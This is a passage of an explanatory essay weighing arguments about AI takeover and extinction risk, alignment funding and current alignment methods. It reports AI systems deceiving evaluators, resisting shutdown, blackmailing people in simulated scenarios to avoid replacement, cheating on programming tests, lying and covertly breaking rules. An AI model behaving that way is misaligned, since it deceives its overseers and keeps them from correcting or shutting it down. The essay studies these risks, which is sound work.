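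Grace's point about short-term goals has held up better. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for chess research. An AI that cares half as much about each year as about the year before would give a reward ten years away about a thousandth the weight of the same reward today, so a slow and risky takeover would rarely be worthwhile for it. Grace doubts that companies have much reason to train AI to care about the very distant future, since people themselves rarely plan a hundred years ahead. But an AI wouldn't need to look that far ahead to have a reason to seek power. If a company asks it to run a project for several years, spending a few months gaining money and influence could easily be worthwhile before the project ends.

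## Why might people fail to notice and correct the failure in time?

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because the failure that matters most would leave nobody able to try again. They also expect an AI's abilities to advance faster than its alignment, and rival developers to keep building it despite the danger. Christiano takes the danger of a takeover seriously but disputes many steps in their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could gain so much power so quickly.

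### One critical attempt

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists some forty reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argues that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time developers run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if they fail on that try, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

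Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. He expects the first alignment methods to resemble a complicated and fragile component that researchers used to train neural networks for decades before they adopted a very simple one that worked much better. He would accept an AGI that did something decisive for humanity's safety, even if it might kill more than a billion people, as long as the chance of that was less than 50%.

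Testing is difficult because developers can't let a dangerous system try to kill them and then correct it. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope it still behaves well where mistakes would be harmful. The first AI to get a real chance of defeating its makers will be one that expects to win. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity and train the AI not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects such training to produce patches that fail in a much more intelligent system.

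Yudkowsky also thinks many problems of superintelligence will appear late. One of them is an AI that deliberately looks better behaved than it is. If this problem first appears about halfway through the sequence, roughly half of the problems will appear only after AI systems have begun to deceive the people looking for them. He presents "halfway" as a guess for someone who knows nothing else about the order.

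In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano argues that researchers can create and study small versions of alignment failures, including deception. If they don't solve deception, humanity loses before the later problems matter, but solving it would let them see those problems and work on them.

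This answers the halfway argument fairly well, provided researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. Yudkowsky doubts they can tell by watching what an AI does, since a deceptive AI would choose its behaviour to mislead them.

Christiano also disputes the idea of a great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He argues that developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so its good behaviour only has to carry over to a slightly more capable version each time. An AI would also struggle to hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. He therefore expects people to see slightly weaker systems at work before anyone builds one that could overpower humanity.

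Even if AI advances in small steps, one step will be the first dangerous one, and more dangerous steps will follow. A reader of Christiano's post suggested an intermediate position, in which good experiments would prevent the embarrassing failures but an irreversible failure that nobody could have prepared for might still happen occasionally. If each new system carried an independent 2% risk of such a failure, the risk over 20 systems would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To keep the total risk low, people would have to learn enough from each system to keep reducing the risk from later ones.

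Christiano shares more of Yudkowsky's pessimism than these objections suggest. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures won't force them to solve it. He doesn't count on a warning that convinces everyone, and he thinks a takeover could well look like a sudden coup. He thinks having only one attempt makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists, who could do the necessary experiments if developers gave them time.

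### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations its training covered, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive achievements, much as people reached the Moon without evolving for rocketry.

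He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals that its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip the landscape bare in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. It still avoids fooling itself about unpleasant facts, as it was trained to, because seeing the world accurately helps with almost any task. But its training to accept being shut down stops working, because shutdown would get in the way of whatever it is now trying to do.

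Soares argues that training teaches an AI to reason well more reliably than it teaches the goal its developers want. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning, just as counting sheep and counting money teach the same arithmetic, but nothing similar steers an AI towards that particular goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs. They lead to bad predictions, which training can correct, but training has no error to correct when a wrong goal produces the right behaviour in every test.

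Some safety rules also conflict with the other things the AI is taught. Yudkowsky compares teaching a capable, goal-directed system to accept shutdown with teaching it arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer during training, but the exception is very likely to fail on new problems.

Both men return to the evolution analogy from their argument about unintended goals. People became clever enough to understand genetic fitness but still invented condoms. Soares adds that humans abruptly overtook other animals on measures such as flying speed and the weight they could carry, without first redesigning their own brains. So the turn he expects doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself.

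Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training and prefers animal breeding, because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until their abilities were far beyond those of current humans. He calls this conclusion tentative, and it should be, because nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

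The two sides also disagree about how fast AI will improve. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* holds that AGI would probably far outperform people as soon as it could do science and engineering, or very soon afterwards. Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at improving AI, and to help with alignment research along the way. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) combines the two views, with gradual and predictable improvement until AI can do research by itself, then a jump to superintelligence. If that is right, several years of smooth progress wouldn't show that the next year will be smooth.

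Soares's claim is similarly hard to test because he said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, since answering them is just another ability. Better theoretical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. He admits that his view is inconvenient in that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

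The claim could still be true, but anyone very confident in it is relying mostly on the theory and on one evolutionary example. Christiano makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky. He argues that if twenty years of evidence supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to use that way of thinking to predict better than people who think differently. Christiano offered to compare forecasts with him.

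*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. The reviewer attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. An AI's behaviour can drift less if people correct its work every day than if it learns by itself for months, but an unsupervised AI is cheaper and more useful.

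### Why would developers carry on?

Researchers might notice the failure and still be unable to correct it. Yudkowsky imagines researchers reading a moderately capable AI's thoughts and discovering that it plans to kill everyone. Their company could refuse to run it, but the discovery wouldn't show them how to build a stronger AI without such plans. Meanwhile, a competitor could catch up and run its own AI. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

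For this reason he thinks a safe but weak AI would not save anyone. The leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, and he thinks any AI able to do that is also dangerous.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the same pressure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from MIRI's governance team. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Every developer might prefer that all of them stop, but one that stops alone loses its lead and gains little time.

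Fear between governments makes it harder to notice and correct a failure in time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that caution looks dangerous to leaders who believe the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so neither side can be sure who is ahead. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

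Christiano agrees that getting everyone to hold back would be very difficult. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of meeting such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. But he thinks it is a mistake to look for a single pivotal act. Aligned AI systems could lower the risk gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up resources and opportunities that a misaligned AI could have used to grow. He adds that a company strong enough to restrict everyone else's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

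They also disagree about whether people could safely use an AI's ideas. Christiano says that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Yudkowsky says that a plan whose effects people could fully work out in advance would be too weak to stop other developers. Mathematicians often check proofs they could never have found, but a plan for changing the world is harder to verify because its effects depend on how other people, and perhaps other AI systems, respond.

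### Reviews of the 2025 book

Many reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought Yudkowsky and Soares claimed more than they showed. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes their evidence as a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, calls the book more accessible than their earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they don't fully explain. Kraus (2025) states his verdict in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Gowers, however, found the book better than the reviews had led him to expect.

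The philosopher William MacAskill is a more interesting critic because he accepts much of the danger. He explained his position in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1–10%. He wants people to try many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow progress when AI begins to do most AI research. Once that happens, he expects three to five years of progress in one year, though he sees a 10–20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

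Bensinger says MIRI considers today's alignment work relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, since future researchers may have help from AI at roughly human level, and may gain time by keeping misaligned systems under control or even making deals with them. Another commenter asks how MacAskill's many small measures would ever together produce an AGI that doesn't kill everyone.

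Whether incremental measures are enough depends on the initial estimate of risk. If ten measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, together they leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. An initial estimate of 20% would fall to 7%, but an estimate of 95% would fall only to about 33%, which would be good reason to look for something more drastic.

Bensinger also offers a weaker argument. Many things have to go right if everyone races to build superintelligence, and it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will, so the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill replies that this isn't what the book argues. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, likewise told Bensinger that such weaker claims matter most for decisions, but that the book's central claim is much stronger and the book fails to justify it. This seems right, since a 10% chance of losing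 everything would justify great caution but not the book's title.

People who worry about AI disagree partly about how to persuade others. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* divides them into incrementalists, who think a moderate message keeps governments and companies listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public would respond to a blunt one. MacAskill describes talking to a potential donor rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI and thought AI would never be stopped.

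### From takeover to extinction

A takeover need not kill everyone, and a disaster that kills billions need not end the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Are people still alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | Possibly |
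| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it | Possibly, and perhaps in comfort |

They argue that extinction needs its own explanation. An initial failure has to cause serious harm, the harm has to spread, and attempts to stop it have to fail. Even after a worldwide catastrophe, people everywhere would have to fail to survive and adapt, although they live in widely separated places and very different conditions. Evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the others. For example, an AI that could wreck the financial system might still be far from able to kill every farmer and islander.

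RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly concluded that it would be extremely hard for an AI to threaten the whole species, because humans are numerous, dispersed and adaptable. The report considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate, but could not rule the possibility out. An AI that succeeded would also need to keep its machines running without people to maintain them.

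Human resilience is less reassuring if the AI is still active after the collapse. People can rebuild after a war or a famine, but a misaligned superintelligence might prevent survivors from rebuilding. Scher and colleagues think permanent disempowerment would plausibly lead to extinction. AI systems might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

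Yudkowsky and Soares object to judging the danger by the routes to catastrophe that people can list, because a superintelligence would consider options nobody had thought of. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics they don't know. He and Soares also think people would lose to a superintelligence about as surely as they lose to a strong chess program, whose moves they can't predict either.

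The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who concludes that humanity is safe because they can't think of a way to destroy it, but it is a much weaker reason to be nearly certain of catastrophe. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI would start with whatever computers, money and access it could obtain. There may be a way to destroy humanity that nobody has thought of, but nobody can check that it would work.

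### Losing influence gradually

In some accounts, people lose power to AI without a decisive battle. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a world in which AI becomes very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really care about. He also describes a more violent possibility, in which influence-seeking AI systems spread through the economy until a crisis makes many of them fail at once, and people can't recover.

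*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, companies and governments have less reason to do what people want. Each replacement may make sense by itself, and a country or company that refused might fall behind.

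Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people permanently, because they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. A tax office has given up much less control if its staff can take the work back tomorrow than if nobody there has known how to do it for twenty years.

The single-attempt argument applies less strongly to a slow loss of this kind, since people would have many chances to notice it, but they might find it just as hard to reverse. By the time most people objected, they could be depending on AI for food, defence and information, and those who profited from the arrangement would have reason to resist change.

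### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have far more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise their work around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They argue that people can limit what an AI has access to, monitor it and build in fail-safes, however intelligent it is and without being sure that its goals are right, much as they do with other risky technology.

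Others expect even a superintelligence to have limits. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

Slow adoption is a more convincing part of this picture for AI that customers buy than for AI that developers use themselves. An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before a hospital approves it. Christiano expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI's first large effects, and sees a real chance that it will take only months.

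The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents were still being tested, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection, and isolation, one of the ordinary safeguards, had failed. But the attack came nowhere near giving AI lasting power over anyone. People discovered and investigated it, and could change how they tested the next system.

The attack fits Christiano's prediction that people would see smaller failures before a fatal one. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he claimed only that some of the worst problems would stay hidden until late. A better test of their disagreement is whether the fixes developers make after such incidents still work in much more capable systems.

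Political events in 2026 lend some support to Yudkowsky's view of competition. Rendall and colleagues record that in September, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The leaders of the industry and the government had received a warning, but they drew opposite conclusions from it.

Time is the main difficulty for Christiano's side. In 2022 he estimated about a 15% chance of a "singularity", a period of explosive technological change, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. His lecture showed that by November 2026 he was taking seriously the chance of superintelligence within a year. When he asked in 2022 whether a shorter timetable should change his views, one reader told him that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky would remain. But the reader also expected a shorter timetable to mean less progress in understanding AI systems,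 fewer useful warnings and a significantly higher p(doom).

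## What does it mean to say that alignment is behind capabilities?

People who say that alignment is behind capabilities may mean that it has far fewer people and much less money, that its results improve more slowly, or that its methods won't be ready when someone builds a dangerous system. Of these, only a lack of ready methods could lead directly to catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on that claim.

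Small budgets and slow progress are evidence that alignment methods will be late, but they don't prove it. If the methods become good enough in 2032 and nobody can build a dangerous system until 2035, they will be ready in time, even if alignment research had less money and progressed more slowly than capabilities research throughout. Alignment research could also be well funded and progress rapidly but still be too late, if the problem turned out to be very hard.

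### People and papers

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more did policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. These figures come from adding up estimated staff numbers at organisations that focus on the subject. The same method gives about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers for 2022. "Technical AI safety" is broader than alignment, since it includes testing models for dangerous abilities and defending them against attack.

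The total is rough. It puts Anthropic at 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, and it leaves out many university researchers and Chinese institutes. A member of one Berkeley centre said his group had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the 10 listed. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of the centre's employees thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

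Safety's share of published research is also small, but it has risen quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
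| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, estimates that safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, even under a very broad definition of safety. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the topics counted as safety include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which have little to do with takeover.

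Newer data suggest a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be just under 3%, less than a third of medical AI's. The conference share is higher partly because it includes 2025 and 2026, when safety research was growing fast, and partly because these conferences publish less applied work.

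More safety papers don't necessarily mean much more work on the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and nine were about control, or ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. However, a lot of research on these topics appears in preprints and blog posts, which the study didn't count.

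The study also suggests that the head count misses many people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text were. Most of the growth has come from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

### Money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

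Much less than $1.85 billion will go to alignment. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of all kinds. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is for "AI resilience", which includes the effects of AI on young people as well as defences against biological and computer attacks. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder may give through another, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

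Governments also fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but some of that money comes from charities and from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 390 times the philanthropic total. The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because data centres cost far more than researchers and the philanthropic total excludes AI companies' own safety spending. If 1% of the $725 billion went to safety, that would be more than $6 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count.

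It would be hard to spend that much well without many more researchers. At the February 2026 summit on existential risk, attendees broadly agreed in their written contributions that the field lacked talented people more than money. In the survey before the summit, attendees could each choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of fourteen, behind areas including advocacy, policy and US-China relations. Most of the attendees already worried about AI, so the low ranking presumably doesn't mean they thought the problem was minor.

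TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the concern that safety funding increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking these companies' systems. But the same fall would probably also cut investment in AI, so safety's share of the total might not change much.

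### OpenAI's promise of 20%

AI companies rarely disclose how much of their computing power they use for alignment, and the best-known promise about it went badly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

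The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company. The pledge came with no public schedule or accounts, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

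### Is alignment research making slower progress?

Capabilities are improving quickly on the broadest measures available. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length rises from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

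Nobody has a comparable index for alignment. To measure capability, testers can usually check whether a model solved a problem, and a model that solves harder problems is more capable. To measure alignment, they have to establish what a model would do in situations they can't safely create, such as a real chance to take power. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result.

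Even a reliable count of bad behaviour would be hard to interpret. Suppose AI agents misbehave half as often per hour of work as they did a year ago, but work ten times as many hours. Their alignment has improved by one measure, yet there are five times as many incidents. If they also have access to more important systems, each incident may do more damage.

Scores on safety tests can rise without any separate progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of language models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety research, which the paper calls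 "safetywashing".

A new model may do better on a truthfulness test because it is more capable or because its safety methods are better. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.6 extra points on the test. A company's old model has 50 points for capability and 60 for truthfulness, and its new one has 80 for capability. The new model should score about 78 on truthfulness even if the company did no special work on it, so that score would not be a sign of separate progress. If it scores 85, the extra seven points may come from better safety methods.

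The correlation is partly good news, because it means that some desirable behaviour comes with capability and needs little separate work. But scores on other benchmarks in the study barely correlated with capability, and on one, more capable models did worse because they knew more that could help someone build weapons. Progress on capabilities therefore won't necessarily solve every safety problem.

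The same research group later tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate about facts but not more honest. A test like this comes closer to measuring alignment alone, though it covers only one kind of dishonesty and can't show how a much more capable system would behave.

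Alignment may well be improving more slowly than capabilities, but nobody can say by how much because there is no common measure for the two. The lack of a common measure also makes it hard for outsiders to test claims that alignment is keeping up. Google, for example, said in December 2025 that its work on safety was advancing at pace with capabilities, according to The Independent.

### Will the methods be ready?

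To judge whether alignment will be late, a forecaster has to estimate when someone will build a dangerous system and when alignment methods will be good enough for it. Suppose she thinks dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2036 or 2045, and good enough methods are equally likely to arrive in 2032 or 2040. If the two dates are independent, alignment is late in three of the six equally likely combinations, so she should put the chance at 50%.

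If dangerous systems arrived five years later in each of the six cases and the dates for alignment stayed the same, alignment would be late in only one, or about 17%. The chance that alignment is late depends on both dates, so counting researchers or papers isn't enough to estimate it. Even if alignment is late, catastrophe isn't guaranteed, since developers might decide not to build the system or might build one that happens to be safe.

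The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a regular assessment of readiness. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and since 2024 it has asked outside experts to grade the leading AI companies on their safety practices. One of the six categories, existential safety, covers how prepared a company is for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table shows the July 2026 grades alongside the existential safety grades from summer 2025, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces.

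| Company | Overall, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 | Existential safety, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | D |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | F |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | D- |
| Meta | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | – |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | – |

Seven reviewers gave the 2026 grades, though not every reviewer graded every category. They used public documents and companies' survey answers from up to 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July. For existential safety, they considered each company's published strategy, how it monitors and controls its models internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give these, and the institute averaged the grades.

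The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". These companies did better than the rest only because they had done more safety research and given outside researchers more support. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His admission is stronger evidence than a low grade, since he knows the work from the inside and had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it is.

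The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems came close to certain danger thresholds. A company that kept such a pledge would have to wait for safety methods before making its systems more capable. Without the pledge, a company is more likely to build a dangerous system before knowing how to align it.

There are good reasons not to treat the grades as precise measurements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Another category, information sharing, includes whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, so a company could lose marks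 for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that openness prevents a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This complaint may be fair for some of the other categories, but it is a weak answer to an F for existential safety, because a customer's controls would do little about a model that was dangerous before the customer received it.

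The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey, which may partly explain some of their low grades. The grades are based on what companies have done and published, and don't measure whether their alignment methods would work on a superintelligence. The grades have risen modestly since 2025, which could mean that companies are better prepared, that they publish more, or that the reviewers have become slightly more generous.

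### Companies' own reasons to pay for alignment

An AI that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so companies have a reason to fund some alignment work without outside pressure. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Christiano had helped develop the training technique. If useful products require alignment, spending on it should grow as AI companies sell more. The figures above may omit much of that spending, because companies can treat it as ordinary product development.

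Small safety budgets therefore don't necessarily mean that companies neglect alignment altogether. But companies have the strongest incentive to fix faults that customers notice. A company will lose business if its coding agent deletes a client's files, while an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over would not drive customers away before then. The conference papers fit this pattern, with 457 on training models to behave as intended and only 34 on scheming and deception. However, scheming may also get fewer papers because it is a newer topic and harder to study.

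Customers may also like behaviour that is bad for them. One of the index's reviewers said that psychosis and suicides associated with chatbots are cases where alignment is arguably working "too well", because the model goes along with whatever the user says. Companies that train for customer satisfaction could make this problem worse while believing they are improving alignment.

The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI an obvious commercial reason to make its agents behave better. A company has less reason to spend heavily on preventing a failure that no system has shown yet, especially if its competitors won't do the same.

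## What can alignment methods do at present, and where do they fail?

Current alignment methods can make an AI system behave much better in situations that people can set up and check. They give much weaker evidence about how it would behave if it believed nobody was testing it, and very little about future systems whose work people can't understand.

### Training on feedback

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions to score the language model's answers during training. In a newer version, another AI system makes most of the comparisons, which is cheaper and covers far more situations.

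In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, describes how much such training achieved during 2025. Early that year, several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most of these models would blackmail people in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down or replaced. The trend made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo, but he now says the memo "didn't age well".

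Researchers call this kind of behaviour agentic misalignment. Anthropic used a fairly simple remedy, writing example answers and training scenarios about the problem and generating artificial comparisons for the reward model. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and it remained at that level when Leike wrote.

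The method depends on a judge who can tell good answers from bad ones. A judge who can't distinguish a correct proof from a convincing wrong one will reward both. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is unclear what a right answer would be, and made little progress.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the developers train it on the revised answers. An AI system then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human feedback.

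OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the rules before it acts. The developers first show a model the rules and collect examples in which it applies them correctly. They then remove the rules from the requests and train the model on those examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried using this method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training examples.

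The training didn't eliminate the behaviour, and a rate of 0.4% matters if a company runs millions of agents. But the researchers designed the tests to elicit misbehaviour, so the rate doesn't show how often o3 misbehaves in ordinary work.

### Audits before release

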